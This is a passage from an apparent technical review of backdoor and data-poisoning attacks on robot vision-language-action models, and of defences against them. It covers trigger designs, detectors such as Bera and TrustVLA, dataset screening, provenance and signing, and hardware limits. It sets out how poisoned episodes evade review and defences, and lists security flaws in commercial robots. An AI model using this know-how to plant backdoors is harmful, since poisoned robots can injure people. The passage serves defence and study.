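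A team with a trusted copy of the original base model can instead compare the weights and reset the parts that changed most. When Fu and colleagues reset a fifth of the modules in their poisoned models, BadVLA remained almost fully effective. The average success rate of INFUSE, which hides in the more stable parts of a model, fell from 100% to 60%, but it was still 99% on the Goal suite. Pruning suspicious parts of the network did more harm than good. In the only complete test, on INFUSE and the Spatial suite, the pruned policy failed all 500 normal runs.

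### Why borrowed defences fail

A defence that runs while the robot is working can respond to the trigger without anyone having to guess it in advance. The simplest methods alter every input to try to destroy the trigger. In Fu and colleagues' tests, heavy image compression and added noise left both attacks fully effective. Compression removes fine detail, but an object such as a red mug remains recognisable.

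Defences borrowed from chatbots have not done much better. Random changes to the instruction gave little protection, and screening instructions with a language model stopped only some attacks. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction blocked an attack but also made the robot fail at its normal tasks.

*TMT* (2026) gives one reason why detectors designed for classifiers transfer badly to robot models. Many of these detectors test how a predicted label responds to changes in the input. A triggered robot may produce a different action at every step, with each action plausible on its own and only the sequence dangerous. The smolVLA attack is an exception because its output is always the same.

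### Erasing the trigger with Bera

Bera, the method introduced in *When Attention Betrays*, removes suspicious parts of the camera image before the policy acts on it. The policy's vision network divides each image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Bera first computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the tokens from some successful clean episodes. It then measures how unusual each new token $z$ is:

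$$d(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Bera measures each token's distance from normal tokens, giving more weight to deviations in directions where normal tokens vary little. It marks every token whose distance exceeds a threshold, which can include tokens from harmless objects that the reference episodes didn't contain.

Bera then narrows the selection using attention, the weight the network gives each patch when it combines information. Li, Fu and colleagues found that a trigger barely changes attention in the early layers but draws it away from the task's objects in the later ones. Bera groups the patches by how much attention they receive in the middle and later layers, and keeps the group that receives the most. It treats a patch in this group as part of the trigger only if the patch is also on the list of unusual tokens.

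Bera then hides these patches, and a separate network fills the gaps using the rest of the image. This network needs training on images from the robot's own tasks, but the policy stays unchanged. When the patches were blanked out without being filled in, the average of clean success and attacks prevented fell from 87.5% to 68.3%.

Li, Fu and colleagues tested Bera on physical robots that had to grasp a can, lift a cube, pull out a tissue and shake hands. They poisoned 30% of the training data so that the checkerboard made the robot do something dangerous, such as hit a teddy bear or the table. The results table shows averages over the four tasks, with 30 trials for each.

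| Model | Attack success before | Attack success with Bera | Clean success before | Clean success with Bera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.3% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | 93.3% | 8.3% | 87.5% | 85.8% |

Without the trigger, success never fell by more than one run in 30 on any task, which could be chance. But preventing the dangerous action did not always allow the robot to complete the user's task. With the trigger present, DexGraspVLA completed the intended task in 74.2% of trials with the Bera defence, compared with 34.2% with the best of six older defences.

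Bera worked less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. The poisoning rate is also far higher than most attackers could achieve in a shared dataset. A weaker backdoor might do less damage, but it might also draw less attention and be harder for Bera to find. The team does not report how much delay analysing and rebuilding images adds.

### Testing a suspected trigger with TrustVLA

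TrustVLA repairs the image only after an alarm, and first checks that covering the suspected trigger makes the alarm stop. Its alarm relies on a pattern in the policy's internal uncertainty. At each layer, TrustVLA passes every token through the policy's output layer, which gives a score $h_k$ for each of $V$ possible output symbols. It turns these scores into a measure of uncertainty:

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{V}\left(e^{h_k}+1\right),\qquad \text{EU}=\frac{V}{S+V}$$

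The uncertainty EU falls towards zero as the scores grow. In a normal scene, EU varies from patch to patch because some parts of the image are more informative for the policy than others. Fu and colleagues found that a trigger makes EU unusually uneven in the early layers, then low and nearly uniform in the later ones. TrustVLA adds up the signs of this pattern into a risk score $R$ and raises an alarm when $R$ exceeds a threshold set on clean episodes.

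After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for patches that receive much more attention in the late layers than on average over all layers. It covers small groups of them, up to about 6% of the image, and recalculates $R$ each time. A group counts as the trigger only if covering it brings $R$ back below the threshold. TrustVLA then fills in that area and lets the policy continue. If no group meets this condition, the robot should stop.

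TrustVLA was tested on OpenVLA against BadVLA and INFUSE, two attacks that require control of training. Each figure below comes from 500 simulated runs, and the arrow shows the change in task success after adding TrustVLA.

| Suite | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 → 98.2% | 0 → 97.6% | 97.6 → 97.4% | 0 → 97.4% |
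| Object | 98.6 → 99.0% | 0 → 90.6% | 98.0 → 98.0% | 0 → 97.4% |
| Goal | 98.0 → 97.8% | 0 → 88.6% | 95.8 → 95.0% | 0 → 93.4% |
| Long | 94.0 → 92.8% | 0 → 84.0% | 92.6 → 92.4% | 0 → 86.6% |

TrustVLA reduced average attack success, measured as the relative loss of task success when the trigger appears, from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. Its detector missed 11 of 4,000 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. Most of the remaining failures therefore happened after detection, when TrustVLA selected the wrong area or the repair damaged something the policy needed. Giving TrustVLA the location of BadVLA's trigger raised average task success on triggered runs from 90.2% to 96.1%.

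The alarm needs enough clean examples for calibration. In a separate test on individual samples, it wrongly flagged 17.2% of clean samples after calibration on five examples, and 2.5% after calibration on 40. A team that moves its robot to a new room may need to calibrate the alarm again.

On clean runs, TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a prediction that took about 103 to 114 milliseconds. With a trigger present, it added 16 to 50 milliseconds on average. But the search for the trigger ran in only 3–8% of those predictions, so each search must have taken roughly 0.4 seconds. A robot working near people would have to pause safely during each search.

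Results on a physical arm were less complete. The team poisoned π0.5 with BadVLA, using a purple wooden block as the trigger, and tested it on two tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the trigger present, the policy succeeded in one of 30 runs on each task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for stacking. Without the trigger, the same poisoned policy succeeded in 17 and 28 runs respectively, so TrustVLA recovered most of the lost successes.

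An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train the backdoor to imitate normal uncertainty. Fu and colleagues tried this at two strengths on the Spatial suite, and TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs at each strength. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and they do not claim that TrustVLA would withstand a determined attacker of this kind.

### What visual defences leave uncovered

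Bera and TrustVLA both depend on finding a small area of the image to remove. No such area exists if the trigger is a word, a change in the colour of the whole image, or the arm's starting position, as in Guo and colleagues' work. Returning the arm to a known position before each task would be a simple precaution against starting-position triggers. If the trigger is the mug that the user wants the robot to pick up, erasing it makes the task impossible.

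Erasing a real object creates another risk. The purple block is still on the table after TrustVLA removes it from the image, and the policy may move the arm into it. Both studies score task success or the attacker's chosen action, so they would not necessarily count such a collision.

Both methods also need access to the policy's internal calculations, so the owner of a robot whose model is closed or runs on a remote server could not install them without the supplier's help.

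*TMT* describes a detector that learns from clean runs what the policy's input tokens normally look like and how they change from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm if either differs too much from normal, so it doesn't have to find the trigger in the image. The developers trained it on three tasks from the Long suite and tested it on the others. It caught all BadVLA runs, 83.4% of GoBA runs and 73.6% of DropVLA runs, where the trigger combined the word "carefully" with a red dot. False alarms stopped 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of clean runs respectively.

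DropVLA's result suggests that a detector can work when the trigger includes a word, but it doesn't show whether the detector would work without the dot. *TMT* also chooses which layers to monitor after a triggered run on a familiar task has been flagged, so protection may be weaker before the first incident. A team that knows the trigger can retrain the policy to ignore it. In *TMT*'s tests, this retraining raised the success rate with the trigger to 92–96% and changed the rate without it by at most 2.2%.

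### How much can inspection find?

Rathbun and colleagues call attacks that insert dangerous episodes directly "trivial to detect via inspection", which is one reason they give for studying recordings that look safe and do harm only through a world model. Bühler and Schutera regard robust defence of VLA models as an open problem, and ask how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect as datasets become larger and more diverse.

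Whether a planted backdoor can be detected depends partly on what the attacker altered. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers recognise each kind of poison, so the judgements below are inferred from how researchers made them.

| Poison | What a reviewer would see | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image and fixed action (smolVLA) | The video stands still | Repeated frames and constant actions |
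| Competent motion for the wrong task (GoBA) | The robot ignores the instruction | Comparing the instruction with the motion |
| Gradual error in the actions (SilentDrift) | A normal, successful demonstration | Comparing actions with positions, or replay |
| Altered motion from a chosen starting position (State Backdoor) | Perhaps an odd starting position | Grouping episodes by starting position |

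Rathbun and colleagues' claim that a human reviewer would spot poisoned demonstrations holds for the smolVLA poison, and probably for GoBA if the reviewer reads the instruction. It doesn't hold for SilentDrift, because the video shows nothing dangerous. An attacker can also choose a wrong task that looks innocent, such as putting a cup on a plate, which a tired reviewer could easily accept.

Dataset size matters most for checks done by people. Watching all 323 episodes in the smolVLA experiment would take about 81 minutes. The community collection of 22,900 episodes has 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Wang and colleagues' corpus has 14,893 hours of real-robot data, which would take one person more than seven years to watch full-time. A program can check every episode of such a corpus for frozen video, but a team that relies on human reviewers will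 have to take a sample.

Suppose a reviewer watches a random share $f$ of the episodes and recognises a poisoned one with probability $d$. If the dataset contains $k$ poisoned episodes, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$1-(1-fd)^k$$

A reviewer who watches 500 episodes from the community collection, and recognizes every poisoned episode they see, has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one if 230 episodes, or 1% of the collection, are poisoned. If only three are poisoned, the chance is 6%, and the reviewer would need to watch about 14,500 episodes to raise it to 95%. If a small fixed number of poisoned episodes is enough to attack a large dataset, sampling becomes less useful as the dataset grows.

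Finding one poisoned episode doesn't reveal the others, so it helps most when the dataset records each episode's contributor. The team can then recheck or remove everything from the same source.

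## How can the origin and integrity of robot data be established?

A team can establish where an episode came from if the people who handled it recorded what they did. Cryptography can show whether the file has changed since a known time. Neither shows that the demonstration was safe or that its instruction was correct. The records are most useful after someone finds a bad episode, because the team can use them to find the models trained on it.

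### A record for one episode

The table gives an invented provenance record for one demonstration of the brick task.

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Contributor 0417 (the laboratory holds the name) | Rechecking one person's other episodes |
| Robot and calibration | Arm 12, calibrated on 3 March | Finding episodes from a badly calibrated arm |
| Software | Recorder version, units, type of action stored | Finding conversion faults |
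| Time | Start time, delay between camera and joint data | Finding mistimed episodes |
| Consent and licence | Operator agreed to commercial training | Deciding who may use the episode |
| Original instruction | "Put the blue brick on the black square" | Undoing a wrong relabelling |
| Edits | Trimmed by 2 seconds, relabelled by a named model | Repeating or reversing each change |
| Synthetic or real | Real (if synthetic, the generator and starting image) | Rechecking videos from the same image |
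| Training use | Dataset version 3, checkpoint B | Finding affected models |

Some of these entries are hard to reconstruct later. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) points out that some information about a physical robot may be available only at start-up. Default settings are also easy to miss, because nobody typed them in. Having the recording software collect these entries automatically is therefore safer than asking an operator to fill in a form afterwards.

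A robot's cameras may film the operator's home or a passer-by who never agreed to be filmed, and software can't provide that consent. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat dataset security as a duty that carries over unchanged from other AI systems, but argue that informed consent and traceability need new definitions for machines that act in the physical world.

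A list of the models trained on each episode is also difficult to keep, because other teams may train on the episode years after its operator uploaded it. Each team therefore has to record exactly which episodes it used, so that someone can later find the models trained on a given episode.

### Detecting one altered episode

Suppose an operator uploads a genuine brick demonstration, and someone with access to the server later adds a trigger word to the instruction and replaces the arm's movement with a fixed position. A cryptographic hash can reveal the change. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single joint reading changes about half the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. If the operator computed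 the hash straight after recording, a buyer can compute it again and see that the two differ, though the comparison doesn't show what changed or who changed it.

An intruder who can replace both a data file and its published hash can make the altered file pass the hash check. A digital signature prevents this. The operator signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The intruder can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

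A dataset needs protection against added and missing episodes as well. If $h_i$ is the hash of episode $i$, including its instruction and provenance record, the publisher can join the $n$ hashes end to end and hash the result:

$$R=H(h_1\,\Vert\,h_2\,\Vert\,\cdots\,\Vert\,h_n)$$

The publisher then signs $R$. If someone adds three poisoned episodes to a set of 320, $R$ changes even though the original 320 hashes do not.

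Honest processing changes the files too, since developers trim, relabel and convert episodes before training. They can record each step in a chain:

$$c_k=H(c_{k-1}\,\Vert\,\text{description of edit }k\,\Vert\,\text{hash of the episode after edit }k)$$

In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry has a value computed partly from the previous entry's value, so changing an old entry changes every later value. Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute every later value, so another party has to keep a copy of the latest value. *Traceable World State* (2026) describes a prototype of such a log, which records a robot's estimates of its surroundings and the evidence for them. The prototype passed 38 conformance tests and detected the log faults that its developers introduced, but they designed it for debugging and evaluation, not for training data.

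A chain of edits records what people claim to have done. An auditor can check the claim by rerunning the named program on the original file and comparing the hashes. This works well for changing an instruction or trimming a table of joint positions. Video is harder to check, because two versions of the same compression software can produce videos that look identical but have different hashes.

### What a valid signature leaves open

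*AuthGuard-R* (2026) discusses signatures on missions for robots controlled by language models. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a message and that nobody has modified it since. It doesn't show that the mission is safe or correctly written. The same applies to a signed demonstration.

In GoBA, human operators actually picked up the box with the warning label, so if they had signed their recordings, every signature would have been valid. An annotator who mistakenly labels a video of a closing drawer "open the drawer" can sign that label in good faith. The altered colours in Rathbun and colleagues' attack on world models would also pass a signature check, because the supplier would sign the images after altering them.

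A signature protects best against an outsider who tampers with someone else's data. An attacker who controls only the training data is usually the contributor, who can sign poisoned episodes too. Signatures still link that contributor's episodes to one key, which makes them easier to find and remove together, but an attacker can avoid this by using several keys.

Under a stricter arrangement, the robot would sign each recording with a key that its operator can't extract. This would stop a contributor from editing the actions afterwards and presenting the result as an original, which is how Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned episodes. It wouldn't stop an operator from performing the wrong task in front of the camera, and it relies on the robot's software being secure.

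### Can the robot's recordings be trusted?

A hash protects an episode only from the moment someone computes it. Before that, images and joint readings travel through the robot's internal network to the recording software, and an intruder could change them on the way.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, audited the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Its internal sensor and control messages were unencrypted, so anyone on the same local network could read them. Its software for streaming video and sound didn't check the digital certificates that prove a server's identity, so an attacker could pose as the real server. A flaw in the Bluetooth set-up also let someone nearby take full control of the robot.

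The audit showed that an intruder could intercept messages and take over the robot, but it didn't demonstrate changes to training logs. An intruder with full control could presumably change a recording before the robot hashed it, or sign a false one with the robot's own key. An intruder might also be able to insert false joint readings into the internal network, but the ability to read messages doesn't establish the ability to forge them, and the audit didn't test whether a forged reading would end up in a dataset.

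A separate study, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), found that Unitree's phone app also effectively skipped a certificate check and that the company's four-legged Go2 had a trivial default password. Weak checks therefore affected more than one program and more than one robot model.

Help Net Security's news article *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* went further than the audit by reporting that captured samples showed the robot sending out audio and video. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the longer technical report, also lists both among the transmitted data. But the samples that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe contain battery, motion, joint and system readings, and they write that they couldn't confirm from their limited inspection that the audio and video channels were used for surveillance. The question matters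 for consent, because people near the robot can't agree to a transfer they don't know about.

It is hard to say how typical the G1's security is. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it the most sophisticated they have seen in a commercial robot, which would mean the average robot is less secure. However, their comparison table lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, while their main findings include encryption keys shared by every unit. This inconsistency makes their ranking weaker evidence than the individual flaws they report.

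*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a more secure design that encrypts communications, verifies the certificates of connecting devices and protects its built-in software with signed hashes. Each device also has its own encryption keys, so breaking into one robot doesn't expose the whole fleet. If each robot had its own signing key as well, a buyer could trace an episode to a particular machine.

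### Keeping the history from recording to policy

*RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that links recorded robot runs to the policies trained on them. In an example included with the software, a robot fails to grasp an object. The software stores hashes of the camera frames, and a model then reviews the recording and cites the frames that show the failure. Another step excludes the run from normal training but keeps it as evidence of a weakness, and this evidence leads to a request for more demonstrations in under-represented parts of the table. If a person overrules a decision, the software records who did so, what they changed and on what evidence.

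Before training, RoboLineage freezes the list of episodes, their hashes and the version of the conversion program in a file called a dataset lock. After training, it stores a hash of the checkpoint with references to the lock, the training code and any earlier policy that the new one came from. A team can use these links to find the models trained on a particular episode.

The experiments mainly tested the review of recordings. Across 500 runs of 25 tasks, RoboLineage's decisions about how to use a run matched those of experts 96.4% of the time. It admitted to the training set about four of the 194 runs that the experts had rejected (2.1%), compared with 31 (16.0%) when the same model just reviewed the video.

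The structured records of this history took up 68 kilobytes per run, less than a thousandth of the size of the raw data. For a batch of 30 runs, the time people spent on work other than collecting data fell from 89.7 to 13.7 minutes, and policies trained on the selected data succeeded about as often as those trained on an expert team's selection (92.7% and 93.1%). Most of the time saved came from automatic review and data preparation, so these results don't show that record-keeping itself saves work.

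In another test, RoboLineage used its history to decide which demonstrations to collect next. After three rounds, a cube-stacking policy succeeded in 83.3% of trials, compared with 70.0% when the planner started each round without the earlier history. This is the most direct evidence that the records improve a policy. The reported experiments don't test the dataset locks and other provenance features separately, or measure resistance to deliberate tampering. An intruder who could rewrite both a file and its stored hash would escape detection by the hash comparison unless someone had signed the hash or kept a copy of it elsewhere.

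Ortega and colleagues record the history of data in a form that other laboratories' software can search. They use PROV, an established standard for describing files, the activities that produced them and the people or programs responsible. Each of these becomes a point in a graph, connected to others by labelled links such as "derived from" or "attributed to". Permanent identifiers for files and authors keep the links usable if the data move to another website.

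Ortega and colleagues applied the model to 4,000 simulated runs of a wheeled robot finding its way through buildings. The graph contains 307,127 statements, about 77 per run, and users can search it for the input files or failure rate of each test configuration. Of the 290 failed runs, 80 came from eight configurations that placed the robot too close to a wall. Knowing the configuration lets researchers distinguish a fault in the test from a fault in the robot, and they could use the same kind of search to find failures that share an operator or a calibration. The work didn't cover human demonstrations or tampering. Ortega and colleagues also had to invent some terms because robotics has few shared standards for such records, and they warn that the initial effort may be too much for small groups.

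The Robot Data Factory, proposed by Haddadin and colleagues, would record this information as the data is collected. Robots would carry out defined missions in purpose-built rooms, and each episode would stay linked to its robot, task and measured outcome. Sensors outside the robot would independently measure what happened. This could also make tampering harder, since someone who falsified the joint log would have to falsify the outside measurements to match, but the proposal doesn't test this.

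Three such facilities are running at a university in Abu Dhabi, one for household work, one for outdoor and marine work, and one for energy work. The proposal's graph of policies improving with better data is only a schematic, and controlled tests of the learning gains are still to come.

### What Hugging Face and LeRobot check

These projects control their own recordings, but Hugging Face hosts community uploads. Each upload is linked to an account, but the account doesn't establish who the uploader is, whether they recorded the episodes or whether the people in the video agreed to appear.

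Hugging Face offers stronger protection for dataset versions. It stores each dataset in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, and every saved version has an identifier computed from its contents and history. A team that records this identifier can later request the same files, while requesting the dataset by name alone may return whatever the uploader published most recently. LeRobot's software can load a specific version, but by default it looks for a tag that names the file format, and an uploader can move that tag to different data.

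Uploaders can sign their versions, but they don't have to. The site also scans files for malware, but this won't catch a poisoned demonstration, which contains no harmful code. LeRobot's standard dataset description covers the type of robot, frame rate, data columns and format version. A program needs these to read the episodes, but the description doesn't include calibration, consent or earlier edits.

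According to Ortega and colleagues, large research releases such as Open X-Embodiment have made data easier to obtain and combine, but people still find datasets mainly through papers, project pages and word of mouth. A merged dataset can therefore be hard to trace to its original recordings.

### Watermarking a dataset

If a developer hides a model's training data, a dataset's owner may still be able to find out whether their data was used by testing the model. A dataset watermark is a deliberate pattern in the training data that produces a recognisable response in any model trained on it. Guo and colleagues propose using their starting-position backdoor as a watermark. The owner adds episodes in which a secret joint position leads to a chosen behaviour. To test a suspect policy, the owner starts the robot from many candidate positions and ranks those positions by how closely the policy's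 response matches that behaviour.

In tests on five datasets, the true key ranked first 97.3% of the time on average and in the top ten 99.7% of the time. The paper puts the odds of getting these results by guessing at about 1 in $10^{14}$ for first place and 1 in $10^{18}$ for the top ten. These figures are puzzling because the top ten is easier to reach by luck, so it should be weaker evidence. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

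To support an accusation of theft, the owner also needs to know how often the test would implicate a model that never used the data, which a comparison with random guessing doesn't show. Guo and colleagues say such a model would show no response, but their reported results cover only models trained on watermarked data. A policy might behave strangely from an unfamiliar starting position for reasons unrelated to the watermark. The watermark also faded with extensive fine-tuning, so a developer could weaken the evidence just by adapting the model to a new robot.

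A more basic objection is that the owner plants a backdoor on purpose. In the attack version, the poisoned episodes reverse every action so that the robot fails. If the watermark uses the same behaviour, every honest customer receives a robot that will fail from a certain starting position. The owner can't warn them which position to avoid without revealing the key. A former employee who knows the key could misuse it, and presenting the key as evidence in a public dispute would expose every other robot trained on the data.

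A milder response, such as a brief pause, would reduce the danger, though a pause at the wrong moment can be unsafe. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would be as easy to recognise as a more dangerous one. A security team that discovered the watermark would struggle to tell it from an attack and might reasonably remove it.

A finished policy can be watermarked without building a hidden failure into it. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, add a faint pattern to the natural randomness in a robot's movements. They prove that this leaves the probabilities of individual actions unchanged, and they detected the pattern in video of physical robots. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) covers a case where the owner can see only the commands sent to the robot. Both methods help show who owns a policy, but not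 which demonstrations it learned from.

### From one bad episode to the affected models

Suppose a reviewer finds that one of contributor 0417's brick episodes contains a planted trigger. The team can start by rechecking everything else from the same contributor, robot and recording session. It then has to trace every converted or synthetic copy of the episode. Deleting the original isn't enough if someone has adapted it to other robot arms, as Wang and colleagues did with human demonstrations.

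Dataset locks then show which training runs used any of those copies, and checkpoint records show which models those runs produced. Other teams may have fine-tuned those models, so the search has to continue through any models derived from them to the robots now in use.

Searching by hash alone would miss most altered copies, because converting or trimming an episode gives it a new hash. The search therefore depends on a record of each change. If six steps separate an episode from a deployed robot, and people record each step 90% of the time, all six are recorded in only $0.9^6$, or 53%, of cases. When a record is missing, the team can compare images and movements to look for copies, but this takes more work and can miss heavily altered ones.

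A model on the resulting list isn't necessarily dangerous. Models trained on the bad episode during their final fine-tuning deserve attention first, because no later training has weakened its effect. Finding the episode also lets the team look for the trigger in the recording. The team can test each affected model, in simulation or with people at a safe distance, on the few words, objects and starting positions that appear in the episode, instead of searching through thousands.

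## What should a team do before training on data it did not collect?

Good records help a team trace a bad episode after someone finds it, but before then the team has to decide which episodes to admit. Suppose a team has a few hundred episodes of its own and wants to add 23,000 from a community collection, not knowing that 230 of those, or 1%, are poisoned.

### What a good screen leaves behind

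Suppose the team runs an automatic screen that flags 90% of poisoned episodes and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 207 | 23 | 230 |
| Clean | about 455 | about 22,315 | 22,770 |
| Total | about 662 | about 22,338 | 23,000 |

About one in three flagged episodes is poisoned. If the team deletes every flagged episode, it loses 2% of the clean data and cuts the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.10%.

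Nobody knows whether the 23 poisoned episodes left after screening are few enough, because it is unclear whether an attack on a robot needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of episodes. If it needs a fixed share, the remaining episodes may do nothing, since their share is about a tenth of the lowest at which researchers have demonstrated an attack on a VLA model. But three episodes were enough to make smolVLA freeze, so the screen may have achieved very little if the number is what matters.

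A smaller attack would be harder to deal with. If the collection contained only three poisoned episodes, the screen would have a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of catching all three. It would still flag about 460 clean episodes, so fewer than one flag in 150 would be correct.

These figures assume that the screen has the same 90% chance of catching each poisoned episode. In practice, an attacker would probably make all their episodes the same way, so the screen might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average of 90% could mean that it catches everything from nine attackers and misses everything from a tenth. The 23 episodes it missed would then all train the same backdoor into the model, which is worse than missing 23 unrelated episodes.

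A second screen therefore helps most if it checks something different from the first. A team could combine a check on the motion with one that compares the motion with the instruction. If the second screen independently caught 90% of what the first one missed, only two or three poisoned episodes would remain, but there would be about 450 more false alarms.

The team also has to measure how well its screen catches faulty episodes. It could add 50 deliberately faulty episodes to a copy of the data and count how many the screen flags. If it flags 45, the true detection rate for that kind of fault is probably between 79% and 96%, so the screen would miss between 10 and 49 of the 230 poisoned episodes. The test doesn't measure how well the screen catches kinds of poison that the team didn't think to include.

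### Before the episodes enter the training set

The team should first quarantine the new data by downloading a fixed version to separate storage and keeping it out of training until the checks are complete. The argument for this comes from other kinds of machine learning. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in three other countries, describes how someone could edit Wikipedia pages just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving no time for anyone to correct them. It cites an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. One remedy is to freeze edits long enough for people to review them. A waiting period for robot data would give other users time to report a bad upload, but nobody seems to have tested this.

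A robotics team has a good reason to keep a quarantined copy of suspicious data, even though the guidance advises against storing it. The team may need the episodes to identify the trigger and find related uploads.

The team can also limit how many episodes it accepts from each contributor. With a limit of 46, an attacker would need five accounts to place 230 episodes. That limit would also reduce the influence of any one operator's bad habits, but it wouldn't stop an attack that needs only three episodes. A limit of two would stop that attack if the attacker had only one account, but it would reduce a collection of 481 datasets, each from a different contributor, to at most 962 episodes.

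A separate limit on each contributor's episodes for each task would be useful, because someone who contributes few episodes overall may have recorded every demonstration of one task. The support for contributor limits is mostly reasoning. The NSA guidance makes a similar suggestion for web data, which is to trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. The SilentDrift experiments give a per-task limit some indirect support, since that attack became much weaker when some tasks had no poisoned episodes.

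People should then review the flagged episodes. At about 15 seconds each, 662 episodes amount to less than three hours of video. Reviewers should replay the recorded actions as well as watch the video, because some poisoned episodes look like normal successes. The evidence that replay improves robot training data comes from generated episodes with accidental errors. No experiment seems to have measured how many poisoned episodes reviewers catch by replaying human demonstrations.

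The review may be most useful for identifying bad sources. Suppose the 230 poisoned episodes came from five accounts, with 46 from each. The screen would flag about 41 episodes per account. Once reviewers confirmed a few of these, the team could remove everything from all five accounts, including the 23 poisoned episodes that the screen missed.

The team shouldn't remove an account over a single unconfirmed flag, because an honest upload of 48 episodes has a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tracing sources also fails if the attacker used a different account for each episode. This argument rests on arithmetic, and no robot experiment has tested it.

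Some flagged episodes will show a good motion with the wrong instruction. If the team has no reason to distrust the contributor, it should correct the instruction before considering deletion. Holk and colleagues' robot experiments support this for accidental errors, since policies did better after relabelling than after removal. If reviewers find deliberate poison, the team should remove the whole upload.

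### Training with a way back

A team knows who made its own recordings and how, so it can use some of them to calibrate its screens and alarms and save others for the last stage of training. In robot experiments, TrustVLA raised fewer false alarms after calibration on more clean examples, and a simple data-poisoning attack had little effect after fine-tuning on clean data. Some backdoors survive such fine-tuning, so finishing with trusted data reduces the risk but does not remove it.

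The team should also train one policy with the outside data and one without it. If the extra 23,000 episodes don't improve the policy, there is no reason to accept the risk. Measuring a small improvement takes many trials, though. With 120 runs of each policy and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 770 runs of each, which most teams can do only in simulation.

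Ordinary success rates won't reveal a backdoor, so the team should also compare both policies' predictions with the actions recorded in the outside episodes. In the drawer example, a policy trained without the planted episode has not learned what the extra word means. If it ignores the word, it predicts a full pull (+1) where the recording shows a full push (−1), a squared error of 4. A policy trained with the planted episode predicts the push, so its error is 0.

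A large fall in error shows that the policy learned something from the episode that it did not learn from the other data. This could be a backdoor or a useful new skill, so a person still has to look at the episodes with the largest falls. Training a separate policy without each of several hundred sources would take a lot of compute, so the team might start by leaving out groups of sources. Robot experiments have shown that similar comparisons can find demonstrations that hurt ordinary performance, but using them to find planted episodes is still only an idea.

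Finally, the team needs a way to withdraw a source after training. Deleting the files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, and experiments on robot models have produced conflicting results on how well further training removes a backdoor. The team should therefore save a checkpoint just before each outside source enters training, and keep the data and settings needed to repeat the later stages. Withdrawal takes the most work when the source entered during pre-training, because the team has to repeat everything that followed. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only database of changes, and advises stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check. These records would help the team retrain without the source, but no published robot experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure.

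### Limits outside the learned policy

Some bad episodes may get through all these checks. A separate controller can still block commands that exceed set limits on force, speed or position, whatever caused them. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends hardware safeguards and checks during operation for this purpose. The limits should be separate from the policy because poisoned data can also corrupt safe behaviour the policy has learned. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the bypassing of safety mechanisms among the effects of backdoors.

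Limiting speed is particularly effective because the energy of a moving arm depends on the square of its speed:

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but about 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. Feng and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, lists limits for force, pressure and energy based on what the human body can withstand.

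Without limits on speed and position, some robots may be strong enough to cause severe injuries. Yang and colleagues' survey of physical AI describes a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoid robots could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. These limits could also stop a lunge caused by misread coordinates, or the jerk when a blocked arm suddenly comes free.

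A robot can do harm with ordinary movements that stay within these limits, such as putting medicine in the wrong tray. SilentDrift's small errors would probably stay within them too, because an error of 1 millimetre per action, at 30 actions per second, adds only 3 centimetres per second to the arm's speed.

A force limit can also be misleading when the robot holds something sharp. A force of 20 newtons spread over 2 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force on 1 square millimetre of a blade produces 2,000. A controller can't distinguish these cases without data on what is in the gripper.

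Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance when the robot is supporting a person, but continuing to move may be worse. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian because it began to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually safe, so no general limit would have ruled it out. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe response for each task. Limits outside the policy are established practice in robotics, but nobody seems to have measured how much they reduce the harm done by a poisoned VLA model.

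### What European law requires

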